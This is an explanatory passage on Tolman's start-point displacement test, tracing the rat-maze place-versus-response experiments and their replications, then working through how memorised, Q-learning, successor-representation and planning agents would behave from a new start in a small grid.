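# Tolman's Start-Point Displacement Test: Does a Trained Agent Have a World Model or Only Learned Responses?

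## What the test is meant to settle

In a start-point displacement test, an animal or artificial agent is trained to travel from one place, A, to a reward at another, B. The experimenter then starts it at a third place, C, and records where it goes. The American psychologist Edward Tolman and his students at Berkeley ran experiments of this kind on rats in the 1940s to find out whether an animal that has learned a route has also learned something about the layout of its surroundings. Researchers now ask the same question about neural networks that play games, steer robots or produce text.

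The simplest version of the test uses a maze shaped like a plus sign, with arms pointing north, east, south and west. A rat starts at the end of the north arm (A) and finds food at the end of the west arm (B). It reaches the junction heading south, so it has to turn right, and after enough trials it does so reliably. The experimenter then starts it from the end of the south arm (C), where a right turn leads east, away from the food, and a left turn leads west. In the terms of *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021), a rat that turns right again is a response learner, because it has learned which turn to make, while a rat that turns left is a place learner, because it has learned where the goal is. The run from C is a probe trial, meaning a single test under changed conditions, with no reward, so that the rat can't learn the correct turn during the test.

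### Habits or a map

Each of the two answers had a school of psychology behind it. Clark L. Hull gave the stimulus-response view perhaps its most complete form in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). He thought learning consisted of strengthening links between stimuli and responses. When a hungry animal does something in the presence of a stimulus and then eats, its hunger drops, and the link between that stimulus and that response grows stronger. With repetition, the stimulus comes to trigger the response automatically, even when the animal is barely hungry. On this view, a rat's run through a maze is a chain of such habits, in which the sight and feel of the junction trigger the right turn. Hull distrusted words like "purpose" and "expectation" and, as Goodman recounts, advised psychologists to think of the animal as a "completely self-maintaining robot".

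Tolman, who called himself a field theorist, thought an animal learns how things in its surroundings relate to each other, for example that one corner, approached in a certain way, leads to another. Together, these relations form a layout, which he came to call a cognitive map. A rat with a map doesn't need a stored turn for the junction, because it can work out the turn from its own location and the food's. Tolman compared the brain of the rat in Hull's theory to a telephone switchboard, with incoming calls from the senses and outgoing messages to the muscles, and the brain of the rat in his own theory to a map room.

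Machine learning has its own terms for most of this. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it currently observes or remembers. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $g$ is the task, and $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the history of observations and actions so far. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its action accordingly. Anything that acts has a policy in this sense, Hull's rat and Tolman's rat alike, so the dispute is about what the policy draws on.

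Two kinds of policy choose actions without predicting their consequences. A memorised action sequence is a fixed list of movements, such as five steps, a right turn and five more steps, replayed in order whatever the agent observes. The only history it needs is how many steps have gone by. A stimulus-response policy is a learned link from each observed situation to an action, such as turning right at a particular junction. Because it uses the current observation at each step, it can cope with a push or a delay that would disrupt a memorised sequence.

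A world model is internal information about how situations and actions lead to other situations, usable for more than one goal. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes its core as a prediction of the next state from the current state and an action, which can be written as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Unlike the formula for a policy, this one does not include the task $g$, so the same model can serve a rat looking for food in the west arm today and for water in the east arm tomorrow. A cognitive map, in the spatial sense, is a world model of a place. An agent with a world model still needs a policy to turn the predictions into a choice, for instance by comparing where each turn would lead.

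### Why the trained route cannot decide

From A, the rat with a list of movements, the rat with a habit at the junction and the rat with a map all run south, turn right and eat. All three make fewer errors and run faster as training goes on, which neither school disputed. Goodman quotes three explanations that Tolman's laboratory considered for a rat that has learned such a maze, and a perfect record on the trained route is consistent with each of them. The rat may have come to prefer paths with certain features, such as a particular pattern of knotholes in the wood. It may have acquired a disposition to turn right at the choice point, or a disposition to head for the place where the food is, under the window or to the left of the radiator.

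An experimenter can't distinguish two policies by adding more training runs from A if both policies pick the same action after every history that can occur on the way from A to B. The policies can differ only after a history that those runs never produce, so the experimenter has to create such a history.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make a similar point with tic-tac-toe. A programmer could write a table that lists the board resulting from each sequence of moves. The table would give perfect predictions, but it seems unhelpful to call it a model of the game. In a displacement test, a big enough table has an entry for C as well, so C has to lie outside the training coverage, which is the set of states, including possible starts, that the agent met in training. An agent that has often set out from C can have a second habit for it.

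### Two definitions of an expectation

Tolman ran into this problem in the wording of his own theory, which said that a rat in a maze comes to "expect" food at the goal. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, reviewed earlier statements of the theory and found that they implied roughly the following definition. If a hungry rat has been trained on path P and is now standing on it, then saying that the rat expects food at location L means that it will run down P.

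They rejected this definition because it left the two schools with nothing to argue about. Hull's side held that the rat learns a tendency to take the trained path when it is hungry, and under this definition Tolman's side held the same. The two sides would differ only in vocabulary, with Tolman's speaking of signs and expectations and Hull's of stimuli and response tendencies. The definition has this problem because the phrase being defined includes the food's location, L, but the behaviour that is supposed to reveal the expectation involves only the path.

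The replacement again starts with a hungry rat that has been trained on path P and now stands on it. But P is now blocked, and other paths lead away from it, one of which points straight at L. Saying that the rat expects food at L now means that it will run down the path that points at L. The location of L now matters because it determines which of the new paths counts as the right one. The two theories can also now make different predictions about a rat, because a tendency to run down P gives no reason to prefer the path pointing at L over its neighbours.

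Both definitions have the same logical form, which Tolman and his co-authors took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap:

$$\text{test conditions} \rightarrow (\text{behaviour} \leftrightarrow \text{expectation})$$

Carnap had proposed this kind of definition for dispositions, which are properties that show only under certain conditions, as sugar's solubility shows only in water. As a result, the definition doesn't classify a rat that nobody has put in the test conditions, and it can't be true or false. Tolman and colleagues said explicitly that they were deciding how to use a word. The factual question was whether any rats fit the definition, and some of theirs did.

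Strictly, the second definition describes a detour test, in which the start stays the same and the experimenter blocks the learned route. The new start comes later in the same paper, in a discussion of a person who reads and believes a sign saying that there is bread in the kitchen. No single movement goes with that belief. A person who isn't hungry does nothing, and a hungry person may go left, right or upstairs, depending on where they are. These responses all depend on the relation between the person's position and the kitchen's. Tolman and colleagues pointed out that someone who knew the kitchen only as the place where all the familiar bread-seeking paths end would be helpless if those paths were all blocked, or if they were in a new location. The displacement test is the second case. Under its definition, an agent that has learned to reach B from A, still has a reason to go there, and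 now starts at C would expect the reward at B if and only if it heads for B.

A stimulus-response theorist could concede that a trained animal behaves sensibly in new situations. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, had already argued that habits alone can produce such behaviour. On this account, a rat that has spent its life running about in open space has a large stock of locomotor habits, many of which would take it from a given start to a given goal. Those habits form a family, and all of them end in the same act, such as eating. Part of that act, such as salivation, comes to occur at the start of the run, and the bodily sensation it produces is linked to the first step of every route in the family. The rat takes the route with the strongest link, which is normally the shortest. So once it has reached a goal by one route a few times, it may switch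 to a better one that it has never practised there.

Hull's example was an older experiment with three dogs that had learned to open a food box by lifting a latch. The experimenter turned the box, which moved the door to a different corner. The sighted dog took the direct way to the new position after its seventh trial. The other two, blind since their first days, were still going the long way round after 44 and 47 trials. Hull supposed that the blind dogs had never built up a proper stock of routes.

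If Hull was right, even an agent without a map may head for B from C, provided it has plenty of experience moving around and first gets a few runs in the new situation. His mechanism has more trouble explaining a correct choice on the first run, because the fragment of the goal response needs those few runs to become attached to the new surroundings. A correct choice on the first probe trial is therefore stronger evidence of a map than a correct choice on the tenth.

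In 1948 Tolman recast his side of the argument as a matter of degree. A rat's map could be a narrow strip map, which connects its position to the goal by little more than a single path, or a comprehensive map, which covers more of the environment. Both may be correct, and both will get the rat from A to B. Tolman held that the difference appears only when the situation changes. He thought the wider map would still let the rat choose properly if the starting position or the available routes changed. Goodman suggests that a strip map may support only response learning and a comprehensive map place learning. If so, a rat that turns the wrong way from C may still have a map, but one that does not extend as far as C.

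### Trained networks and the term "world model"

Anyone who relies on a trained network is in the position of the psychologist who has only seen the rat run from A. They know that it succeeded under certain conditions, but not what it will do under others. Li and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement between those who think that networks superficially mimic their training data and those who think that networks build models of the process that generated the data. They add that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over beyond the test distribution. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of world models to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, and so react more safely. The article also describes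 a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. If an agent can delete files or move heavy objects, it would be good to know about such a weakness in advance.

"World model" has several current meanings, and a displacement test bears on only some of them. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition. Some researchers use the term for systems that generate realistic video with no notion of an action. The survey proposes calling these generative world simulators, to distinguish them from predictive world models, which forecast what follows from an action and support decisions. *Agentic World Modeling* notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while a reinforcement learning practitioner may judge it by whether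 it improves performance on a task. In Zhu's account, even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly, which would make it very hard to ask whether an agent has a world model or only learned responses.

The claim that a network has a world model can also be weak or strong. The weak sense, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic Large Language Models*, requires only that an observer can decode the state of the world from the network's internal activity. The strong sense also requires that the model be coherent, that the network use it, and that it support generalisation to new situations. Li and colleagues deliberately define a world model as a representation of states and leave the effects of actions to later work.

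An agent in a displacement test needs information about the effects of its actions. Suppose an agent's internal activity registers perfectly which arm of the plus-maze it is in, but the agent has no information about where a left or right turn would take it. An observer could tell from this activity that the agent is at C, but the agent would still have no basis for turning left.

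## What the rats did in the original experiments

Of the Berkeley experiments that Tolman described in 1948, the closest to a start-point displacement test was one that B. F. Ritchie ran on 50 rats. From the new start, the rats did better than a fixed turning habit would have allowed, but they did not simply run to B. Two better-known studies from 1946, one with a plus-maze and one with a "sunburst" maze, did not start trained rats from an unfamiliar place.

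### Ritchie's rotated start

Ritchie's rats learned to run across a table, through an alley and on to the arms of a simple T. Half of them always found food at the end of one arm, and half at the end of the other. Each rat had 20 trials over seven days. On the eighth day, Ritchie rotated the table and the starting path 180 degrees, so that the rats set out from the opposite side of the room, and added a fan of new paths around the table. The rats ran across the table into the central alley, as in training, and found it blocked. They came back and tried nearly all the new paths, going a few steps down each. Within seven minutes, 42 of the 50 rats had chosen one and run out along it.

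A rat with an accurate map of the room should have picked the path that pointed at the food. Tolman reported that the rats tended to pick paths that ran straight towards the food side of the room rather than towards the food itself. He concluded that their maps were accurate enough to show which side the food was on, but not its exact position.

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews 47 experiments with radiating paths, including Ritchie's, and notes that Ritchie's report shows no significant preference for the direct path. This doesn't contradict Tolman, who claimed only a tendency towards one side. But the rats' behaviour as a group did not meet the definition of an expectation that Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish had adopted in 1946.

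The result is still evidence against a fixed turn. A rat that had learned to turn left at the T would also turn left when started from the opposite side of the room, which would take it towards the wrong side. Something attractive in one part of the room, such as a window, can't explain the choices of both groups either, because the two groups had eaten on opposite sides and tended to go to opposite sides. However, a rat could choose the correct side without knowing where the food was. It might have learned to head in a certain compass direction or towards one of the lamps in the room. The rats also had several minutes to explore before they settled on a path, and from the new start they first ran into the old alley.

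### The plus-maze study of 1946

In the plus-maze study by Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, rats ran from two opposite start arms throughout training, so the study was not a displacement test. According to Goodman, the place group always found food in the same arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the response group, the experimenters moved the food whenever they changed the start, so that the same turn always led to it.

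The study compared how quickly the two groups learned to make ten errorless runs in a row. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group met this criterion, but only three of the eight rats in the response group did so within 72 trials. *An Application of Geometric Principles to the Place-Versus-Response Issue* (Williams, 1974) adds that no place rat needed more than eight trials, presumably not counting the ten errorless runs. Tolman and his co-authors concluded that rats can acquire both dispositions, but that orienting towards the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than learning to turn right.

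This is a large difference, but it doesn't show what a rat would do from a start it had never used. The place group trained from both starts, so a rat in that group could have learned a separate habit for each. The result is hard to explain if rats learn turns, because the place group would have learned two turns faster than the other group learned one. It is easier to explain if rats learn to approach something they can see, hear or smell, since a single approach habit would have worked from both starts.

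The rats may well have had something in the room to approach. Duvelle and Grieves recount that Ritchie, working in the same laboratory a year later, found that rats in a plus-maze consistently chose the direction of their home cages, which stood in a fixed position in the room. When he removed the cages, he called the change in their performance "astounding". Other critics pointed out that the place group always ran in the same compass direction from the junction, so its rats may have learned a direction rather than a place.

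### One start in training, another in the probe

In 1948, Hugh Blodgett, a former doctoral student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan published the first plus-maze study with a single start in training and a separate probe trial. They trained rats to run to one goal arm, in surroundings that looked the same on all sides except for a ten-inch reflective disc just outside the maze. For the probe, they kept the start in place and moved the disc to the opposite side of the room. A rat that used the disc to find the food would go to the opposite arm, while a rat that had learned a turn would make the same turn as before.

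Most of the rats made the same turn. Blodgett and McCutchan concluded that, under their conditions, the rats were more disposed to make a particular response than to go to a particular place, the reverse of what Tolman's group had found. Goodman points out that running towards a single disc can also be a learned response. The experiment therefore could not have produced good evidence for a map. It showed that rats can follow a turning habit rather than a landmark when there is only one landmark.

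Later researchers kept the single start in training but placed many objects around the maze. In the probe they left the objects in place and moved the rat to the opposite arm, which corresponds to starting the agent at C. *Response Learning Versus Place Learning* (Davids, 1956) describes an early test of this kind on ten female albino rats. For four days the rats practised left and right turns alternately, six trials a day. Davids then trained them to turn right for food until they made 11 correct runs out of 12, and gave each rat one run from a new start 180 degrees from the old one.

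Eight rats ran to the place where they had been eating, and two turned right again. Davids gives the probability of such a split by chance as 0.055. That is the one-sided figure, the probability that at least eight of ten rats would go to the old food arm if each chose at random:

$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{56}{1024} \approx 0.055$$

Since many psychologists at the time expected the rats to repeat the turn, a fairer test would count a majority of eight or more in either direction, which doubles the probability to 0.11. The days of alternating turns may also have helped, because the rats had already practised turning left many times when the probe required it. Davids concluded cautiously that where there are marked cues both inside and outside the maze, there was "some evidence" that place learning is simpler, but that the rats also seemed to have learned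 something more than the location of the food.

In better-known experiments with the same probe, rats also tended to go to the place rather than repeat the turn, at least early in training. Whyte describes one by Packard and McGaugh (1996), in which significantly more untreated rats went to the place than repeated the turn after 28 training trials, and one by Chang and Gold (2003), in which five of six rats went to the place after 20. In both, the preference reversed with further training. So the claim that a rat started at C runs to B has decent support, provided that the training was short and the room had plenty of visual cues.

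### The sunburst maze

The sunburst maze, a detour test, gave Tolman's group its most famous result. Karl Lashley had reported in 1929 that a couple of his rats pushed back the cover of a maze near the start, climbed out and ran straight across the top to the food. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish wanted to know whether rats would take such a short cut when the old route was no longer available.

Tolman and colleagues trained 56 female rats to cross a round table three feet wide, go through a walled alley, and then turn left, right and right again onto a long straight path to the food. A 5-watt lamp behind the food box was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five complete runs, they blocked the alley, removed the rest of the route and attached 18 new paths to the table, 10 degrees apart. Six of the paths were short because the room was too small for full-length ones on that side.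 The final count covered only the other 12.

Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, which stopped four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Another nine (17%) took path 1, at the edge of the fan, which ran straight towards the food side of the room. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the blocked alley. If the rats had picked among the 12 paths at random, about four or five would have taken path 6, and 19 or more would have done so less than once in ten million experiments. Something evidently drew the rats to path 6, and the lamp was the obvious candidate.

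The lamp stood almost exactly where the food had been, so the rats may simply have run towards the light, as training had rewarded them for doing. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the rats needed a landmark to work out where they were, and that the lamp was that landmark, not a signal to approach. During training, a rat on the last stretch faced the lamp head-on, whereas on path 6 the light reached it at an angle of 50 degrees. If the rats had treated these two views as the same signal, they should have treated the views from paths 5 and 7 the same way, where the light came in at 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats took either of those paths.

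Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, argues that this reply also causes trouble for the map account, because the narrow peak at path 6 is hard to explain on either account. Paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food, so a rat with a map should have found them nearly as good as path 6, and the rats' choices should have spread over all three. The paths looked alike and were only 10 degrees apart, so the rats would have needed a remarkable ability to tell directions apart to prefer path 6 so sharply.

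Scent could produce a narrow peak. The experimenters turned the table between rats so that no rat could follow another's scent across it, but they had nailed the 18 paths to a fixed frame. Scent from the first few rats to choose path 6 might have attracted later rats to it. If so, the choices were not independent, and the odds of one in ten million don't apply. Duvelle and Grieves doubt that scent explains the result, because other laboratories also left the paths in place and found no preference for the short cut.

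Other laboratories soon tried to repeat the experiment. In 1947, Gentry, Brown and Kaplan used the same maze and procedure, except that all 18 paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6. Tolman and colleagues had suggested that the rats that missed the short cut needed more training, so Gentry's team gave another group nine extra trials. By the end of these trials, every rat went directly through the alley to the food, but again none took path 6 in the test. Moving the lamp in the test or using a 40-watt bulb did not change this result.

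In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats on a longer maze with eight choice points, which let them count errors to check that the rats had learned the route. The average fell to 0.35 errors per run. In the test, most rats took one of the two paths next to the blocked one, although those paths led away from the food. The table compares these results with those of the original experiment and a recent experiment on people.

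| Experiment | Took the direct path | Took one of the two paths next to the blocked route |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman and colleagues, 1946 | 36% | 9% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan, 1947, original training | 0% | 37.5% |
| The same team, nine extra trials | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee, 1948, longer maze | 5% | 52.5% |
| People in a virtual maze without a lamp, 2018 | 5% | 35% |

In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual copy of the maze. When a light marked the goal in both training and test, path 6 was the most popular choice, though only 20% of participants took it. When even lighting replaced the lamp, 5% took it. This suggests that, at least in people, the light accounted for much of the preference for path 6.

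The lamp objection explains less about the rats than one might expect. Duvelle and Grieves found 13 published studies, including the original, which covered 47 experiments. Subjects preferred the short cut at above-chance rates in 17% of the experiments, but they followed or avoided a visual cue such as the lamp in only 6%. In 32% they preferred paths next to the blocked route, and in 26% they had no preference. If rats naturally ran to the light in this maze, most of the replications with a lamp should have produced the original result by accident. In 1958, Birch and Korn found that the lamp gained influence after 20 further training trials. When they moved it to the other side of the room, every rat that made a final choice went to that side. But the rats in the original experiment had completed only five full runs.

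The few positive replications also give little support to the idea that rats use a map. One came from a group of four blind rats, and another did not recur in a second experiment within the same study. Young, Greenberg and Paton (1967), in *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps*, removed the visual cues from the maze, and the rats still tended to take paths on the right, in the general direction of the food. The training route had contained more right turns than left turns. When the experimenters equalised the turns and ended the route with a left turn, the tendency disappeared. So a habit of turning right had looked like knowledge of where the food was. Anyone designing a displacement test should make sure that the most practised movement does not lead from C towards B.

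Even a rat with a map could sensibly take a path next to the blocked one. Olton argued in 1979 that an animal whose usual route is blocked has good reason to go round the obstacle and rejoin the route further on rather than try a new one. If the rats were doing this, they should have preferred whichever neighbouring path was more likely to cross the old route. Duvelle and Grieves checked this across the experiments and found no such preference. They think it more likely that many rats had learned to leave the table in a certain direction and took the nearest available path. In Ritchie's experiment, the preference for neighbouring paths broke down when the rats entered from the opposite side, which fits a habit tied to the view from the original start. But untrained rats also favour the paths next to the alley, so part of the preference may come from the shape of the apparatus.

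None of this explains why 19 rats took path 6 in 1946. The rats were unusual because they came from strains bred for good or bad maze performance and had just spent 18 days in another maze. The scoring was also unusual, because when a rat chose one of the short paths, which led away from the food, the experimenters let it continue and counted its next choice. Only eight rats chose a short path first, and four of them then took path 1, so the scoring can't account for the peak at path 6. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that no single feature explains the discrepancy. The original result remains an outlier, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

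### What tips a rat towards the place or the turn

Tolman did not expect every rat to have a broad map. In 1948 he listed four things that seemed to produce narrow strip maps: brain damage, too few cues in the environment, too many repetitions of the trained route, and overly strong motivation or frustration. Goodman treats the list as a good forecast of later findings.

The visual surroundings have the clearest effect. In rooms with many different objects around the maze, rats learn places faster than turns, and in a probe they tend to go to the trained place. When the surroundings are uniform, rats usually favor the turn. In their 1948 experiment with radiating paths, Kendler and Gasser deliberately gave their rats little to see outside the maze and hung a strong light above the choice point, where it could not mark the goal. Williams reports that two-thirds of the rats took the path that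 had led to food in training and 5.6% took the shortest path to the goal.

The time between training trials also matters. Goodman cites two studies, from 1949 and 2015, in which rats learned places quickly when trials were about 30 seconds apart and slowly when they were 15 to 30 minutes apart. The rats learned turns faster with the longer gaps. Spreading training over a long day may therefore encourage the turning habit that the probe is supposed to detect.

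Stressing rats by restraining them or exposing them to the smell of a predator makes them learn turns faster and repeat them more often in the probe. Injections of stress hormones have similar effects. In some of these experiments, a drug that reduces anxiety blocked the effect. One explanation is that stress impairs memory for places, so the rat relies on the turning habit. Stress may also be why rats that swim to a hidden platform often behave differently from rats that run for food. In water mazes, rats may show no early preference, or may favour the turn at first and the place later. Findings on sex are less consistent. Some experimenters found that female rats favoured the place when their oestrogen levels were high and the turn when they were low, but others found no preference at either stage.

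In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle proposed an explanation for much of this variation. In his account, as Williams summarises it, the speed of learning depends on the proportion of the available cues that are relevant, meaning that they reliably indicate the correct path. Suppose that $E$ cues come from outside the maze and $M$ from the maze itself and the rat's own movements. In a place task the outside cues are relevant, and in a response task the others are, so the proportions are

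$$\text{place: } \frac{E}{E+M} \qquad\qquad \text{response: } \frac{M}{E+M}$$

The two fractions add up to one, so adding objects to the room should speed up place learning and slow down response learning. Chang and Gold found in 2004 that extra visual cues did make a response task harder. Counting cues is not enough, though, because some matter more than others. Restle ranked the rats' own cages first, then windows and other objects in a well-lit room, then differences in lighting. By this reasoning, the place group of 1946 learned so fast because the room around the maze, which included the cages, was full of relevant cues. Blodgett and McCutchan's rats kept making the same turn because their room had almost no cues except a disc.

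Restle concluded that there is "nothing in the nature of a rat" that makes it a place learner or a response learner. He argued that a rat uses whatever relevant cues it has, and that further experiments to prove that rats are naturally one or the other would be "fruitless". His colleagues seem to have agreed, since a comment on his review about a decade later noted that few new studies of the question had appeared. When researchers returned to the plus-maze, they used the probe from the opposite arm to find out which strategy an individual animal was using after a given course of training.

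## What each kind of agent should do from a new start

The plus-maze probe has two outcomes of interest, so it can sort agents into at most two groups. But at least five kinds of agent could be running the maze, and some that work in different ways fall into the same group. A grid small enough to work through by hand shows which of them behave differently from a new start.

The grid has 25 squares, each with a column number and a row number from 0 to 4. At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and if it runs into the outer wall it stays where it is. Training starts at A, in the bottom left corner at (0,0), and ends with a reward at B, at (2,4). The trained route goes four steps up and two steps right. The new start, C, is in the bottom right corner at (4,0).

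$$
\begin{array}{c|ccccc}
4 & \cdot & \cdot & B & \cdot & \cdot \\
3 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
2 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\
0 & A & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & C \\ \hline
 & 0 & 1 & 2 & 3 & 4
\end{array}
$$

B is six steps from both A and C. There are 15 shortest routes from C to B, each with four steps up and two steps left. An agent that chose every move at random would follow one of them with probability $15/4^6$, or about 0.4%, so a six-step run is very unlikely to be luck.

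### A list of moves and a table of values

From C, an agent with a memorised action sequence goes up four squares to (4,4), tries twice to go right, and ends against the wall, two squares from B. Its first four moves all lie on a shortest route to B, so an experimenter who recorded only its initial direction would count the run as a success. The rats in the sunburst maze without visual cues posed the same problem, because their habit of turning right took them roughly towards the food.

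Q-learning is a standard way to train a stimulus-response policy. The agent keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, which here means each square and each direction. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the update that the agent makes after moving from $s$ to $s'$:

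$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward on arriving at $s'$, $\eta$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is a prediction error, which compares the old estimate with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest number in its current square and breaks ties at random.

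Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 1 and every entry starts at 0. A trainer leads the agent along the route, so it never visits any other square. Only the last step earns a reward, so the first run changes only the entry for going right from (1,4), which becomes 1. On the second run, the entry for going right from (0,4) becomes 0.9. The values spread back by one square per run, so after six runs, the entry for going up from A is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

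All four entries for C are still 0, so the agent moves at random from C. If it wanders onto the trained route, it follows the entries there to B. Given enough time it will always reach B, so its arrival is little evidence of a world model unless the experimenter also counts the steps.

Now suppose the trainer starts the agent from many squares, including C, until the values settle. At C, going up and going left are then both worth 0.59, while going down or right, which leaves the agent where it is, is worth 0.53. The agent now runs from C to B in six steps, although the table doesn't record which square lies above C or where B is. Changing the start therefore catches an agent that has memorised a sequence of moves, but a stimulus-response policy trained on enough squares still passes. If a neural network replaces the table, there are no blank entries, so the agent will favour some move at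 C even without training there, and that move may be right or wrong.

### Heading for stored coordinates

Another agent stores only the coordinates of B and can sense its own. At C it subtracts its position from B's and gets (−2, 4), or two steps left and four up. It reaches B in six steps even if it has never been near C. Its only information about what actions do is a rule that applies everywhere: up adds one to the row number, left subtracts one from the column number, and so on. Whether this rule is a world model is debatable. It serves any goal, as the definition requires, but it amounts to assuming that there are no walls inside the grid.

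An animal can also reach a goal from an unfamiliar position by steering relative to a landmark, and a memory for places may even slow it down. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* (Geerts, Chersi and colleagues, 2020) discusses an experiment in which rats swam to a hidden platform at a fixed distance and direction from a landmark. The experimenters moved the platform and the landmark together after every four trials. On the first trial after a move, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory for places, found the platform faster than healthy rats, which first searched where the platform had been.

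### A table of expected visits

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between a table of action values and a full model. It is a learned table, $M$, of how often the agent will visit each state from each other state under its current policy, with later visits discounted. The agent separately learns the reward $R$ in each state. It gets the value of its current state by multiplying the expected visits by the rewards and adding up:

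$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, show how the table follows from single steps. Let $T$ be the matrix of probabilities of going from one state to another in one step under the current policy, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. Then

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

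The last three squares of the trained route make a small example. The agent always goes right, from (0,4) to (1,4) to B, and the run ends there. With the squares in that order and a discount of 0.9,

$$
T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The top row describes an agent at (0,4). It is on that square now, which counts as 1. It will be on (1,4) in one step, which counts as 0.9, and on B in two steps, which counts as 0.81. With a reward of 1 at B, the last column gives the value of each square. These values are 0.9 times those in the Q-learning table because $M$ also counts the present square. Carvalho and colleagues start the count one step later, which removes the difference. The order of the values is the same either way.

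The zeros show a weakness of the method. An agent that always goes right never returns to (0,4), so if the reward moved there, the table would give (1,4) a value of zero, although it is only one step away. If the agent had instead moved left or right at random along the same three squares, staying put whenever it hit an end, the table would be

$$
M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.36 & 3.10 & 2.54 \\ 3.10 & 3.79 & 3.10 \\ 2.54 & 3.10 & 4.36 \end{pmatrix}
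$$

With the reward at (0,4), the first column now gives the values, which rise steadily towards the reward. So how useful a successor representation is depends on what the agent was doing when it learned the table.

The same is true at C. If the agent has only ever followed the trained route, the row for C is blank and it chooses at random. But suppose it first wandered at random over the whole open grid, with no reward anywhere, and all its later runs started from A. Its table then gives the expected number of discounted visits to B as 0.10 from C, 0.11 from the square to the left of C and 0.14 from the square above it. The agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value, so it goes up first and reaches B in six steps. These values are well below 0.59 because they describe an agent that wanders, but the agent only needs to know which is highest. A Q-learning agent would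 have learned nothing from the same wandering, because without rewards all its entries stay at 0.

Russek and colleagues simulated this in a grid version of an experiment from Tolman's time. The agents explored a maze at random, then learned about a reward by being repeatedly placed directly on its square. On the first test run, the successor agent had the shortest path from the start. A comparison agent that learned only the values of squares had no useful preference, even though it could look one step ahead. In the simulations in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, agents that explored before any reward appeared learned the task faster afterwards than agents trained directly.

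### Searching a transition model

A planner stores, for each square and action, the square that action leads to. To get from C to B, it can list the squares it would reach in one step, then in two, and so on, noting which square it reached each one from. It goes through 19 squares, including C, before it gets to those six steps away, which include B. It then traces the route back from B to C.

The planner can also calculate values. Value iteration, one of the methods that Carvalho and colleagues describe, goes through all the squares repeatedly and updates each one:

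$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The term $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition model. If the run ends at B, the squares next to B get a value of 1 on the first pass, and C gets 0.59 on the sixth. The Q-learning agent reached the same value for C through rewarded practice from there, while the planner computes it without ever running from C.

A planner does need to have learned what the moves around C do. If its model covers only the seven squares of the trained route, it has a strip map in Tolman's sense. At C it has nothing to search, so it wanders just as the Q-learning agent does. A planner with a simple rule about directions could work out the missing squares, but it would be relying on the same assumption as the agent with stored coordinates.

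Planning also takes more computation at the moment of choice. The number of operations in each pass of value iteration grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. This is trivial for 25 squares, but for a city it is a good reason to rely on stored values or expected visits instead.

### Moving the reward or adding a wall

Four of the five kinds of agent run from C to B in six steps, given enough coverage. Two further changes distinguish these four. In both, the agent starts at C and passes if it takes a shortest open route on its first run.

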